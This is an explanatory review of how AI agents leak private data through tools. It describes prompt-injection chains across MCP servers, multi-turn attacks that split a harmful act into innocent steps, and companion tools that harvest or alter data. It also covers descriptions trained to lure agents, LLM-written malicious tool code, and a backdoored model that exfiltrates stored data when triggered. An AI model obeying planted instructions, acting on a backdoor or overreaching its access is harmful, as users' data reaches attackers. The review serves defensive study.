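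The one-tool experiment doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that tools increase leakage even without an attacker, because every trial included an attack. Without tools, the models never leaked the secret in response to harmless questions.

### Chains across MCP servers

An attacker needs the right tools in the same agent. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers to find out how common such tools are. It divides the attack into three phases, in which the agent takes in planted instructions, collects private data, and discloses it. A language model read the tools' descriptions and marked 5,666 tools as possibly useful for one of these phases. The researchers then ran those tools in Cursor and checked the results by hand.

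| What the tool can do | Tools | Servers with such a tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch text from outside | 487 | 128 |
| Read private data | 406 | 155 |
| Send text out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

These tools aren't necessarily faulty, since an email tool has to send email. The 27.2% are servers that could contribute to a chain, and most of them could complete one only in combination with another server. The true share may be higher, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get.

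Zhao and colleagues then assembled ten chains from popular tools and tried each one ten times in Cursor, with automatic execution switched on. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The most successful chain, which worked eight times, read a web page, opened a local file and sent it through Gmail. The only chain that never worked required the agent to read a web page, fetch work plans and publish them as the name of a folder in a music collection. The researchers conclude that models follow a chain more readily when its tools plausibly belong together.

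They also tried the combination of web page, local file and Gmail on several models, using five applications and three wordings of the planted text. Adding up their trials gives the following totals:

| Model | Successful trials | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 | 16% |
| Cursor's automatic choice of model | 9 of 15 | 60% |
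| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 | 71% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 | 75% |

The choice of model matters, and the two models that resisted were among the strongest of 2025. The application can matter too. Nine of the 12 successes against GPT-4.1 occurred in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, although the researchers say that each model behaves similarly across applications. The attacks that failed against those two models used only three fixed wordings, and an attacker who rewrote the text after each failure might have done better.

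Automatic execution made the attacks easier, and it is a common setting. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users approve all calls automatically.

### When reading a web page sends data out

Even a chatbot that can only read web pages has a sink tool. As in Unit 42's web page attack, planted text can make it request an address that contains private data, which the attacker's server then logs.

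Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, tested such attacks on ChatGPT in two experiments. They controlled a web page but had no access to the model's weights or internal instructions. The page looked harmless in a browser but contained hidden text that the chatbot would read.

The first experiment tested whether the hidden text could divert ChatGPT 5.3 from summarising the page. An older technique, which words the text as if the task were already complete, succeeded in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). The researchers' new technique, which words it as if the user's real request were only an example, succeeded in 121 of 168 (72%).

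In the second experiment, ChatGPT 5.2 leaked an invented user's birthday, which was stored in the chatbot's memory. The chatbot read the page, followed it to another page with text designed to weaken its safety training, and then requested a web address containing the birthday. The attacker's server recorded all three requests within five seconds.

The 72% is therefore the success rate of the redirection, and Yang and colleagues report no rate for the complete leak. They wrote all the prompts in Korean, assumed that the attacker can predict the user's request, and found that small changes in tone affected the results. But their experiments show that planted text could still redirect a widely used chatbot in 2026, months after GPT-5 had resisted every attempt by Zhao and colleagues.

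### When the user is the attacker

The user is the victim in all the attacks described so far, but the person giving the agent instructions can also be the attacker, such as a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account. They could ask the shop's agent to look up ten customers to check their addresses, then put the details into a short report, and then email the report to a courier. None of these requests looks unusual, but the courier's email address belongs to the attacker.

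*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studies these sequences under the name Sequential Tool Attack Chaining. In its main example, the attacker asks an agent to compress an important document into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy. Finally, the attacker asks it to free space by deleting all ZIP files, which destroys the only remaining copy. The study covers ten kinds of harm, so its results concern harmful tool use in general, not just leaks.

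The researchers automated the attack with several language models:

1. A generator plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last one does harm.
2. A verifier runs each call in a test environment and repairs the ones that fail.
3. A writer invents the user messages that would lead to the harmless calls.
4. A planner presents this invented conversation to the real agent as its history, and tries to obtain the last call with up to three further messages.

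The resulting benchmark has 483 cases. The researchers tested agents on eight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average. GPT-4.1 carried out the harmful call in 93.4% of cases. Magistral Small had the lowest rate, 77.8%, and often wasn't capable enough to complete the request. By the last message, the agents had explicitly refused in only 1.2% of cases on average.

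The chain accounts for only part of the attack's success. Across 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single request for the harmful last step, without the invented history, succeeded 72.8% of the time. The history therefore added about 22 percentage points.

The attacker in these tests also knew the tools, the available data and the state of the environment. In a smaller test of 32 tasks on real MCP servers, the attacker could see only the tool schemas. Attacks that used a prepared chain had a 35.5% success rate against GPT-4.1, compared with 12.5% when the attacker improvised. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the attacks had succeeded, and Li and colleagues ran each test only once.

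There is some evidence that real attackers work this way. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on an espionage campaign, whose operators split their attacks into small tasks that looked innocent.

### Why checks on single calls miss these attacks

Suppose the shop checks each tool call on its own before running it. The agent tries to send an email to alex@example.com that mentions a Visa card ending in 4417. The email answers Alex's question if the card is his, but leaks Dana's data if it is hers. The call is identical in both cases, so a check based only on the call has to allow both or block both.

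The same is true of the other attacks. Deleting all ZIP files is reasonable unless one of them contains the only copy of a document. The owner of a GitHub account is allowed to open a pull request, but whether the pull request leaks anything depends on where its text came from.

Meged found this problem in the coding agents he attacked. One component approved a command because it looked safe, and another published the output because that was the default. He told Help Net Security that neither decision was wrong on its own, but together they leaked the secret. Anthropic fixed each flaw he reported, and he then found another route. The last route used no connection to an attacker's server.

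A check therefore needs information about earlier calls. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session, for example, compares each call with the previous ones. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend watching for suspicious sequences, such as fetching a web page, then reading a private file and sending a message.

Giving a language model the whole history is less reliable. Li and colleagues added several defences to the GPT-4.1 agent's instructions, and two of these defences told the agent to consider the entire conversation before acting.

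| Defence | Attack success after one message | After three messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Summarise what the user has been trying to do | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh the harms and benefits of each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Follow safety rules learned from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

As a defence, weighing harms and benefits helped considerably at first, but most of the effect disappeared once the attacker could send two more messages. Attackers who knew the exact wording of a defence did 7 to 10 points worse. They tried to argue their way around it and gave up the natural flow of requests that had made the attack work.

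Defences that separate the user's instructions from text in tool results (covered in a later section) don't stop this attacker, because the harmful requests come from the user. The application needs to limit what each user may do, or require another person to confirm dangerous actions.

### How far filters for planted instructions help

When the attack arrives in a ticket or web page, the application can try to catch it before the model reads it. A filter might look for phrases typical of injections, measure how unusual the text is, or use another language model to classify it. Developers can also mark outside text with special tags and tell the model not to follow instructions inside them.

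Evertz and colleagues tried five such defences on their four agents trained for tool use. The defences cut attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, but Llama 3.1 70B still leaked the secret in 24.35% of attempts. These figures are averages over all five defences, so one of them could have done better.

Tests with fixed attacks tend to overstate how well filters work, because a real attacker can change the text until it gets through. *AutoDojo* (2026) measures the difference by using a language model to rewrite planted instructions. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the attacks succeeded after rewriting. The attacks also worked better when the user's request was vague, so an employee who tells the shop's agent to deal with the new tickets is probably at greater risk than one who asks for the order number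 in a particular ticket.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that got past published defences. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a stronger attacker, a group of agents that search for effective texts and share notes. The group succeeded even against the most robust models tested. More capable models were also better at coordinating the search, so progress in AI may strengthen attackers as well as defenders.

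A filter still has some value because it can stop copied attacks and force an attacker to spend more effort. But the attacker needs only one success. If a filter lets through a fraction $p$ of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ gets through is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a filter stops 99% of malicious tickets, an attacker who files 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. The model may still not follow the instructions in that ticket, and the shop may notice the other 99, but the filter doesn't guarantee that Dana's record is safe.

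*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. The only defence that prevented leaks was ordinary program code that inspected each answer before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret in the test.

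That filter protected planted secrets in answers to the user. In the shop, a filter would also have to inspect the arguments of `send_email`. It couldn't block all card digits, because the shop sometimes needs to email them to their owner, so it would have to track whose record they came from.

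## How a malicious tool collects or alters the data of other tools

In the attacks on the shop described so far, none of the shop's tools was malicious and the attacker supplied only text. An attacker can also supply a tool. Suppose the shop's developer installs a free tool called `format_address`, which puts addresses into the format that couriers require. It does this correctly, but its author keeps a copy of every address. When Dana Reyes reports another broken lamp, the agent looks up her record, passes her address to `format_address` and emails the courier. The courier collects the lamp as usual, but the tool's author now has Dana's address.

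### How the context reaches the tool

A tool normally receives only the arguments of its own calls, but its developer writes the schema the model follows to fill them in. A malicious developer can therefore add an argument for data from the model's context, as in ToolLeak.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, list three conditions for stealing a victim's context this way:

1. The agent selects the malicious tool.
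2. The agent passes the context to the tool as arguments.
3. The tool's code sends the arguments to the attacker.

If the tool runs on the attacker's server, the third condition is met automatically, because the arguments arrive there with the call. A tool that runs on the user's machine needs code to send the arguments to the attacker.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a local tool also inherits the agent's access to files, which often include the agent's memory, its reference documents and the user's passwords. The tool can read these files without the model's help, but it usually still depends on the arguments the model passes to it for data from the current conversation.

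### Attaching one tool to another

*Les Dissonances*, by Li and colleagues, describes an attack called Cross-Tool Harvesting and Polluting (XTHP). The attacker chooses a popular tool and writes a companion tool that supposedly prepares its input or checks its output. The agent then tends to run the companion just before or after the popular tool, which lets the companion copy the data that passes through it (harvesting) or alter that data (polluting).

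The researchers' main example uses LangChain's YouTube search tool, which expects the search terms and the number of results in one piece of text, separated by a comma. Their companion tool offers to put the text into this format. The attack works as follows:

1. A user asks the agent for videos about a presidential candidate.
2. The agent passes the search terms to the companion.
3. The companion forwards them to the attacker's server, which returns correctly formatted text. For most searches the terms stay the same, but for this candidate the server replaces them with a search for a scandal.
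4. The agent gives the text to the real YouTube tool, which returns videos about the scandal.

The attacker can record the user's searches and influence what the user sees, while the YouTube tool works as documented. A reviewer reading the companion tool's code would find only that it contacts a server, as many legitimate tools do.

The position of the companion determines what the attacker can do:

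| Companion runs | Data the attacker can copy | Data the attacker can alter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the other tool | Details of the request and results of earlier calls | The other tool's input, and through it the result |
| After the other tool | The same, plus the other tool's result | The result, before the agent uses it |

One companion tool ran after a financial tool, supposedly to check its data, but raised the reported stock price by 10%. Another was described as checking a location the user had entered, and took the user's current address as an input for comparison. The agent supplied the address whenever it was in the context.

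Agents called companion tools even when they didn't need them. For example, the researchers wrote a companion that looks up the stock symbols a Yahoo Finance tool requires. GPT-4o mini already knew the symbols and could use the finance tool alone, but it still tended to call the companion. Li and colleagues explain that agents often prefer outside information to what the model remembers. Other companions checked web addresses or JSON, which many tools take as input, so one companion could attach to many tools.

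The attack is harder if a legitimate tool already does the same job, so the researchers also rewrote descriptions automatically to make a model more likely to choose the malicious tool. In one test with Qwen 2.5, the agent chose a malicious search tool advertised as fast over Google Search for all 30 queries.

### How many tools the attack works on

To find out how widely XTHP applies, Li and colleagues built Chord, a program that creates companions for a given tool and tests them:

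1. GPT-4o reads the tool's description and writes two companions, one to run before the tool and one to run after it.
2. A test agent receives five requests suited to the tool. If it runs a companion in fewer than three of the five rounds, Chord improves the description and tries again.
3. Chord adds an argument for data related to the tool, and checks whether the agent fills it in.
4. Chord then checks whether the companion can alter the tool's input or result.

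The researchers collected 281 tools for LangChain and LlamaIndex, another open-source framework. They left out tools that needed paid accounts or a complicated set-up, and tested the remaining 66.

| Framework | Tools tested | Companion ran | Data harvested | Data polluted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain | 37 | 27 (73%) | 27 (73%) | 22 (59%) |
| LlamaIndex | 29 | 23 (79%) | 21 (72%) | 23 (79%) |
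| Both | 66 | 50 (76%) | 48 (73%) | 45 (68%) |

Li and colleagues give the same headline figures, rounded down to 75%, 72% and 68%, in their preprint and in the version published at NDSS 2026, a security conference. Both introductions describe the 72% and 68% as shares of the tools where a companion ran, but the published results show that they are shares of all 66 tools. Of the 50 tools where a companion ran, Chord harvested data from 96% and polluted the data of 90%.

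A tool counts as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds, in either position. Among the tools where a companion ran, the median success rate for running before the tool was 100% in both frameworks, while the median for running after it was 60% in LangChain and 80% in LlamaIndex. Polluting was less reliable, with a success rate of at least 40% for half of the affected tools.

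These figures apply to requests that Chord wrote for the tool being tested, on an agent that already had the companion installed, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would lose data. The affected tools aren't malicious, but their developers can sometimes make the attack harder. If the YouTube tool took the search terms and the number of results as separate arguments, an agent would have less reason to call a companion.

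The researchers also gave the LangChain companions to agents on other models. Companions placed before a tool ran in 75.2% of cases with GPT-4o, 57.9% with GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9% with Llama 4 Scout. Li and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more prone to the attack because they understand how the two tools relate. Llama 4 Scout often failed for simpler reasons, such as calling both tools at once or inventing tool names. GPT-4o also wrote the companions, which may have given them an advantage on that model.

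### Training a model to write the description

An XTHP companion depends on the agent using a particular kind of tool. In ContextLeak, an attack by Jia and colleagues, the attacker instead tries to create a tool that an agent will call for almost any request in a field such as travel or medicine. The attacker trains a language model to write the tool's name and description, and can design the tool's arguments to collect the user's request, the conversation history or the list of installed tools.

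The training uses simulated users, so the attacker doesn't need anyone's real data. Jia and colleagues created 800 of them from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks in many fields. Each simulated user has a request, three earlier exchanges with the agent, and three to five honest tools. The researchers then repeated the following steps 300 times:

1. The attacking model, Qwen3-8B, writes 512 candidate names and descriptions.
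2. Each candidate joins the tools of one simulated user, and a test agent decides which tool to call and with what arguments.
3. A program scores each candidate by whether the agent chose it and how much context the agent passed to it.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacking model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring descriptions.

If $C$ is the simulated context and $A$ the arguments, the score is

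$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{arg}}(C, A) & \text{if the agent selects the tool} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

$$R_{\text{arg}} = (1-\lambda)\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(C, A)}{\max(|C|, |A|)}\right) + \lambda\, r_{\text{len}}(C, A).$$

$\text{Lev}$ is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, so the first part is 1 for an exact copy. The second part, $r_{\text{len}}$, falls when the lengths differ, and $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 0.5, balances the two parts. For tool lists, $R_{\text{arg}}$ is the share of tool names that the agent passed on. A candidate earns 1 point for being selected even if it obtains nothing, so the model can first learn to get its tool selected and then to obtain more data.

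Another component extracts lessons from successful and failed candidates and adds some of them to the attacking model's instructions. This raised the selection rate by 4 to 9 percentage points.

Jia and colleagues tested the resulting tools on 200 new simulated users from the same fields:

| Target | Agent selected the tool | Data obtained when selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's request | 92% | Similarity of 0.99 to the original wording |
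| Conversation history | 89% | Similarity of 0.85 to the original wording |
| List of installed tools | 86% | 65% of the tool names |

The last column covers only the cases where the agent selected the tool, so the attack obtained about 56% of the tool names across all users.

ToolHijacker, an older attack that optimises only for selection, came close on the first condition. The agent selected its tool for 85% of requests, and the arguments still had a similarity of 0.74 to the user's request. Many legitimate tools need much of the request to work, so this part of the context leaks fairly easily. The extra training made a larger difference for the conversation history, where ToolHijacker reached a similarity of only 0.54.

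The descriptions also worked on models that the attacker hadn't trained against. On six other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, agents selected the tool in 56–85% of cases, depending on the model and the target. Agents using the original model selected it in 70–83% of cases for unfamiliar fields and tasks from a different collection.

The most realistic test used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 20 tools. The agent selected the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. In those cases, the arguments had a similarity of 0.77 to the conversation history. The selection rate was much lower than in the other tests, but a tool that obtains a fifth of its users' conversations would still be a serious problem. The low rate could be due to the model, the application or the larger number of tools. Jia and colleagues found separately that performance declined as they added honest tools.

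They also suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow descriptions better. Their results only partly support this. GPT-5.1 selected the tool more often than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 mini selected it more often than GPT-5.1 when the target was the user's request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate.

With ContextLeak, the agent usually called the malicious tool first and then called no other tools. The attacker therefore got the conversation but not the results of other tools, and a user might notice that the agent hadn't done the task. XTHP doesn't share this limitation. In the shop, ContextLeak could reveal Dana's question about her card, while an XTHP companion that runs after `lookup_customer` could also obtain the card details.

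### Why filters miss these descriptions

The filters in the previous section look for text that gives the model orders, but the descriptions in these attacks read more like ordinary product documentation. Jia and colleagues ran four detectors on 200 malicious and 200 honest descriptions. The detectors missed 97–100% of the malicious ones and flagged at most 2% of the honest ones. Stricter rules about forceful wording wouldn't necessarily help, because Li and colleagues found that popular honest tools also contain emphatic instructions about when to use them.

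Another approach is to train the agent's model to ignore planted instructions. Jia and colleagues tested three such models, all based on Llama 3 8B. For attacks on the user's request, the selection rate fell from 43% to 10% with SecAlign and to 8% with StruQ, but only to 42% with the newer Meta-SecAlign.

The researchers attribute the two improvements to weaker tool use in general, but the evidence is mixed. With SecAlign, the agent chose the correct honest tool for 17% of requests, down only slightly from 18%, although the quality of its arguments fell from 3.55 to 2.57 out of 10. The unmodified model was already so bad at choosing tools that the test can't show how this training would affect a useful agent.

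Li and colleagues tried four defences against XTHP on ten tools. One of them, AirGapAgent, removes data the task doesn't require from a tool's arguments, like the Minimizer described earlier. For companions that ran before the other tool, harvesting succeeded in 49% of attempts without a defence and in 50–59% with one, depending on the defence. The sample is too small to conclude that the defences made harvesting more likely, but they clearly didn't prevent it. A companion's description makes the data seem relevant to the task, so a filter that looks for irrelevant data is unlikely to remove it.

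The researchers also attacked two systems with stricter designs. One of them, IsolateGPT, keeps tools apart and asks the user before one tool can access another's data. The researchers added a companion tool that supposedly calculated the tax and tip on a taxi fare, and IsolateGPT included it in the plan in all ten runs. The user could still refuse permission, but the request would look reasonable.

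The other system, ACE, plans the task before it looks at the available tools, then searches for tools that match the plan. Tool descriptions therefore can't influence the plan, but they can still influence the matching. ACE chose the malicious tool every time that tool's description was closer to the planned step than the honest tool's description. Both tests used a single taxi example, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

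### Malicious code and scanners

Scanners can also examine the tool's code. To test them, Hu and colleagues first needed a large collection of malicious tools, so they built MalTool, a system that uses language models to write them. They defined 13 kinds of malicious behaviour:

| What the code attacks | Behaviours |
| --- | --- |
| Private data | Sending arguments to the attacker, storing them for later, sending local files, searching for passwords and keys, using stolen keys |
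| The agent's data and programs | Adding false records to its memory, deleting files, deleting database records, downloading the attacker's programs |
| Availability | Overloading the processor, overloading the graphics chip, delaying the response, encrypting files |

MalTool runs each program in a controlled environment and checks whether it has the intended effect. To test code that sends files to the attacker, for instance, it creates a file and checks whether a test server receives the contents. It also rejects programs whose structure is too similar to earlier ones, since a scanner that recognised one could recognise the rest.

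The models' safety training didn't stop them from producing malicious tools. Every model tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, eventually produced working tools for all 13 behaviours. With the commercial models, each tool cost between 1 and 4 cents.

Hu and colleagues produced 1,300 purely malicious tools, then inserted malicious code into 5,727 real tools from public registries. The modified tools are a better test, since few people would keep a tool that does nothing useful. In a sample of 130 modified tools, every tool performed both its advertised function and the malicious one.

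The table shows how six scanners handled the two behaviours most relevant to data theft. The false alarm rates are averages over 1,147 non-malicious code repositories, calculated from the researchers' results for each category.

| Scanner | Missed tools that send arguments to the attacker | Missed tools that search for passwords and keys | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal | 100% | 100% | 0% |
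| Bandit | 16.8% | 5.2% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 62.6% | 60.8% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 46.9% | 66.9% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 13.6% | 90.0% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 66.0% | 71.0% | 36% |
| All six combined | 9.3% | 4.3% | 66% |

The combined scanner flags a tool if any of the six scanners does. It misses few malicious tools but also flags about two thirds of benign repositories. Suppose a registry has 1,000 repositories, ten of which secretly send arguments to an attacker. The combined scanner would find about nine of the ten but raise about 650 false alarms. Nobody could review all of these carefully, and reviewers might start to ignore them.

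Current scanners have limited effectiveness across all 13 behaviours, as Hu and colleagues conclude, but Cisco's scanner did well on stolen arguments. In the same example, it would also find about nine of the ten and raise only about six false alarms. A registry could use it for this purpose and look for other tools to catch what it misses, including 90% of password searches.

Attackers may evade scanners more often than these tests suggest, because MalTool didn't revise its programs in response to the scan results. Scanners also can't examine code on someone else's server. When an attacker hosts the tool, the agent sends it the arguments as part of normal use, and the code that copies them never reaches the user's machine.

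### When the model is malicious

An attacker can also reach the data through the model while leaving the tools untouched. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, demonstrate this with an attack called Back-Reveal, which works as follows:

1. The attacker trains an open model to help with a particular field, such as caring for people with Alzheimer's disease, and publishes it. The training also gives the model a hidden behaviour, or backdoor.
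2. A user downloads the model and connects it to two honest tools, one that reads stored information about the user and one that makes web requests.
3. The user's request contains certain words that are common in the field, and these trigger the backdoor.
4. The model reads the stored information and includes it, in encoded form, in a web request to the attacker's server.
5. The server returns useful information, so the model's answer looks normal.

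Zhang and Pei tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using invented user data. The backdoor activated in 94–99% of requests that contained the trigger words. It also activated in at most 1.2% of general requests, or at most 0.3% when the trigger had two or more words. The models' scores on a conversation benchmark fell by 0.9%, so users would be unlikely to notice a drop in quality.

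The server can also continue the attack over several turns. If it has the user's name but not their location, it can return text that mentions regional differences, which may lead the agent to ask where the user lives. Zhang and Pei estimate that this would reveal about 7.8 of ten personal details within five turns if the user always cooperates. If the user had a 50% chance of continuing in the intended direction each turn, the estimate would be 2.6.

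The estimates for longer conversations were calculated from separate success rates, without observing whole conversations. With the measured success rates, the paper's formula gives only about 5 to 6.5 details for a fully cooperative user. The single-turn results are therefore much stronger evidence than these estimates.

Developers need to check for malicious models as well as malicious tools. Removing the malicious tool ends an XTHP or ContextLeak attack, but Back-Reveal is in the model, so replacing the tools wouldn't stop it, and every tool could pass a review of its schema and code. Zhang and Pei recommend checking where a model comes from and testing it for hidden triggers by examining its tool calls as well as its text, but they didn't test these measures. Their attack requires the victim to run a model that the attacker has trained, so it doesn't apply to someone who uses a model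 directly from a company they trust.

### Whether anyone would install such a tool

The main objection to research on malicious tools is that the attacker must first persuade a developer to add the tool to the agent, whereas in the earlier attack on the shop they only had to file a ticket. All the success rates in this section are for agents that already have the malicious tool, so Chord's 75% does not measure how likely a given agent is to be attacked.

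But the people harmed by the attack often have no say in which tools are installed. Dana doesn't choose the shop's tools and can't inspect them. If the developer installs one malicious tool, every customer who uses the agent is at risk.

Developers also have many tools to choose from. Hu and colleagues report that the registry mcp.so hosted more than 20,000 tools about a year after its launch, and another registry, skillsmp, accumulated over 934,000 within months. An attacker who can produce a tool for a few cents could publish hundreds under different names.

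According to Li and colleagues, LangChain and LlamaIndex have guidelines for contributed tools, but these aren't designed to find security threats. Some platforms, including the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, let developers publish tools without any review. Li and colleagues also cite outside auditors who found dozens of exploitable flaws in community tools. These flaws show that unsafe code gets published, but they aren't evidence of malicious intent.

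A developer may also install a tool without considering it individually. Frameworks group related tools into toolkits, and LangChain's documentation recommends importing the whole toolkit so that the agent can choose among its tools. If an attacker hid a malicious tool in a useful toolkit, the developer might never read that tool's description.

Carefully reviewing a tool's description has limited value if the description can change afterwards. Li and colleagues demonstrated a toolkit that loads the names and descriptions of its tools from a server when it starts. Reviewers see only a harmless general description in the code, and the server can supply the malicious one later. Tools on MCP servers are vulnerable to the same attack because the client requests their schemas from the server.

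None of these four studies documents a real victim. Hu and colleagues mention a separate 2026 study of malicious tools already in circulation, but they don't report how many it found. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a malicious tool could get into a registry and steal data once installed, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. A developer who uses a few tools from well-known companies faces much less risk than one who imports large toolkits from strangers.

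Developers can reduce the risk from changed descriptions by saving each tool's schema when they approve the tool and blocking the tool if the schema later changes. In the shop, this would stop `format_address` from adding an argument for card details after approval. It wouldn't stop the tool's author from copying the addresses, because the tool needs them to work and the copying happens on a server the shop can't see.

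## How to record and display tool calls without spreading secrets

Suppose the shop finds out that `format_address` has been copying its customers' addresses. It has to warn those customers, so it needs to know which addresses the tool received. A log of the agent's calls can show them if it includes the arguments. But a log of every argument and result is a second copy of all the data the agent has handled. It puts data from the help desk, the customer database and the mail server in one place, so a thief who breaks into the logging service can get that data without breaking into the other three.

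A log of tool names alone would do little harm if it leaked, but the shop would learn from it only that the agent called `format_address` 900 times. Investigators usually need the arguments, the results and the order of the calls. The shop therefore has to keep enough detail to reconstruct an incident without letting everyone who maintains the system read every customer's data.

### Leaks from panels, sessions and settings files

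Clawdbot, an open-source assistant later renamed Moltbot, runs on the user's own hardware and connects to messaging apps. In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln found hundreds of its control panels on the public internet, according to a summary of his article in AppSec Adventures' *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026). The panels gave strangers access to keys and conversation histories, and some let them run commands as the owner. *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that the histories included private chats and file exchanges.

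The blog HackingPassion reports that O'Reilly's search found over 1,800 panels, but that only eight had no authentication at all. The larger number therefore overstates how many histories a stranger could read.

Udinmwen (2026) describes a second case, from November 2026, in *'I leaked secrets'*. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find a configuration file and read far more than it needed, including live passwords. It read entire credential files in ten sessions over three weeks. The account comes from NordLayer, a security company with a commercial interest in such stories. Even if no outsider saw these sessions, the passwords entered the assistant's context each time, and any service that recorded the tool results would have stored them again.

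Secrets can also build up in files that few developers think of as logs. When a user of Claude Code approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command in a settings file, along with any password in it. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. They contained 2,539 secrets, in about 2% of the affected repositories. Claude Code tells Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, to ignore the file, but that rule is saved only on the developer's machine, so it isn't copied with the project.

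Lakera, another security company, scanned about 46,500 published software packages and found the same file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Of those files, 33, or one in 13, contained live credentials.

### What tracing tools record by default

*Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from the logging standard OpenTelemetry, makes the field for the model's input, `gen_ai.input.messages`, opt-in. Software that follows the conventions therefore leaves it out unless a developer asks for it. An older OpenTelemetry document says that instrumentation should not capture user input or model output by default.

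A tool call's arguments and its result also have their own separate fields. `gen_ai.input.messages` contains the whole chat history, including tool arguments and results, so a developer who turns that field on to investigate one wrong argument also starts recording everything the customers write.

These conventions are still changing. By June 2026, OpenTelemetry had moved them to their own repository. In August, the software vendor TrueFoundry described them as still in development. It said that content capture was opt-in and that support varied between programming languages. Developers should therefore check what their library sends rather than rely on the standard's default.

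Holmwood had to set one variable to turn on Claude Code's telemetry, and he set others for tool details, tool content and user prompts. Claude Code sends the records to a receiver that the user chooses. OpenAI's Codex also lets users configure its telemetry through variables or a settings file.

Leaving content out is a sensible default, but it keeps the shop from seeing which addresses `format_address` received. Recording everything would fill the log with card digits.

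### Sorting the fields

The shop can avoid this choice by deciding field by field. It knows its own tool schemas, so it can assign each argument and each part of a result to a class before the agent goes into use:

| Class | Fields in the shop | What goes into the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational | Tool name, time, duration, success or failure | The value itself |
| Identifier | Customer number, email address | A code that allows matching |
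| Sensitive detail | Card digits, street address | Nothing, or a note that the field was present |
| Free text | Ticket text, email body, error message | A reference to a restricted store |
| Secret | Passwords, access tokens | Nothing, and nothing in the restricted store either |

New fields should start in the strictest class, so if the database team adds a date of birth to the customer record, it stays out of the log until somebody decides to include it.

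The application should do this sorting before the record leaves its own process. Once a card number reaches an outside logging service, copies may exist in queues, search indexes and backups, and deleting them all is difficult. NHI Mgmt Group's *Why is tool-result telemetry riskier than token or cost metrics?* also recommends classifying data before export. It advises limiting exported fields to identifiers, timestamps and coarse status codes where possible, and redacting file paths, command fragments and complete tool outputs.

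Applying that advice to a coding agent would remove most of what an investigator wants to read. The restricted store solves this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store and putting a pointer to the text and a hash of it in the log. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, which lets an investigator check that the stored copy hasn't changed. This design also keeps the log small when a search tool returns fifty pages.

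Free text is the hardest class to redact because secrets can appear anywhere in it. Redaction programs usually search for patterns, such as the prefix that a cloud company gives its keys. Apiiro found that two common scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, mostly miss passwords typed into commands, because a password after `PGPASSWORD=` looks like any other word. The application can catch secrets it already holds, such as its database password, by searching each record for the exact string, although this would miss an encoded copy.

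Developers can also keep a secret out of the command by using a variable in its place. In one of Holmwood's tests, the agent's command contained the variable `$env:COMPUTERNAME`, and the command shell filled in the computer's name only when the command ran, so the agent's log recorded only the variable. If a command refers to a password in the same way, the log contains only the variable's name. The password can still leak through the operating system's own record of the process, which showed the filled-in value in Holmwood's test.

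Few studies have measured error rates for redaction in agent logs. El Yagoubi and colleagues' masking program stopped most leaks between agents, but it relied on a list of each agent's permitted fields, which a program searching a customer's complaint for secrets doesn't have.

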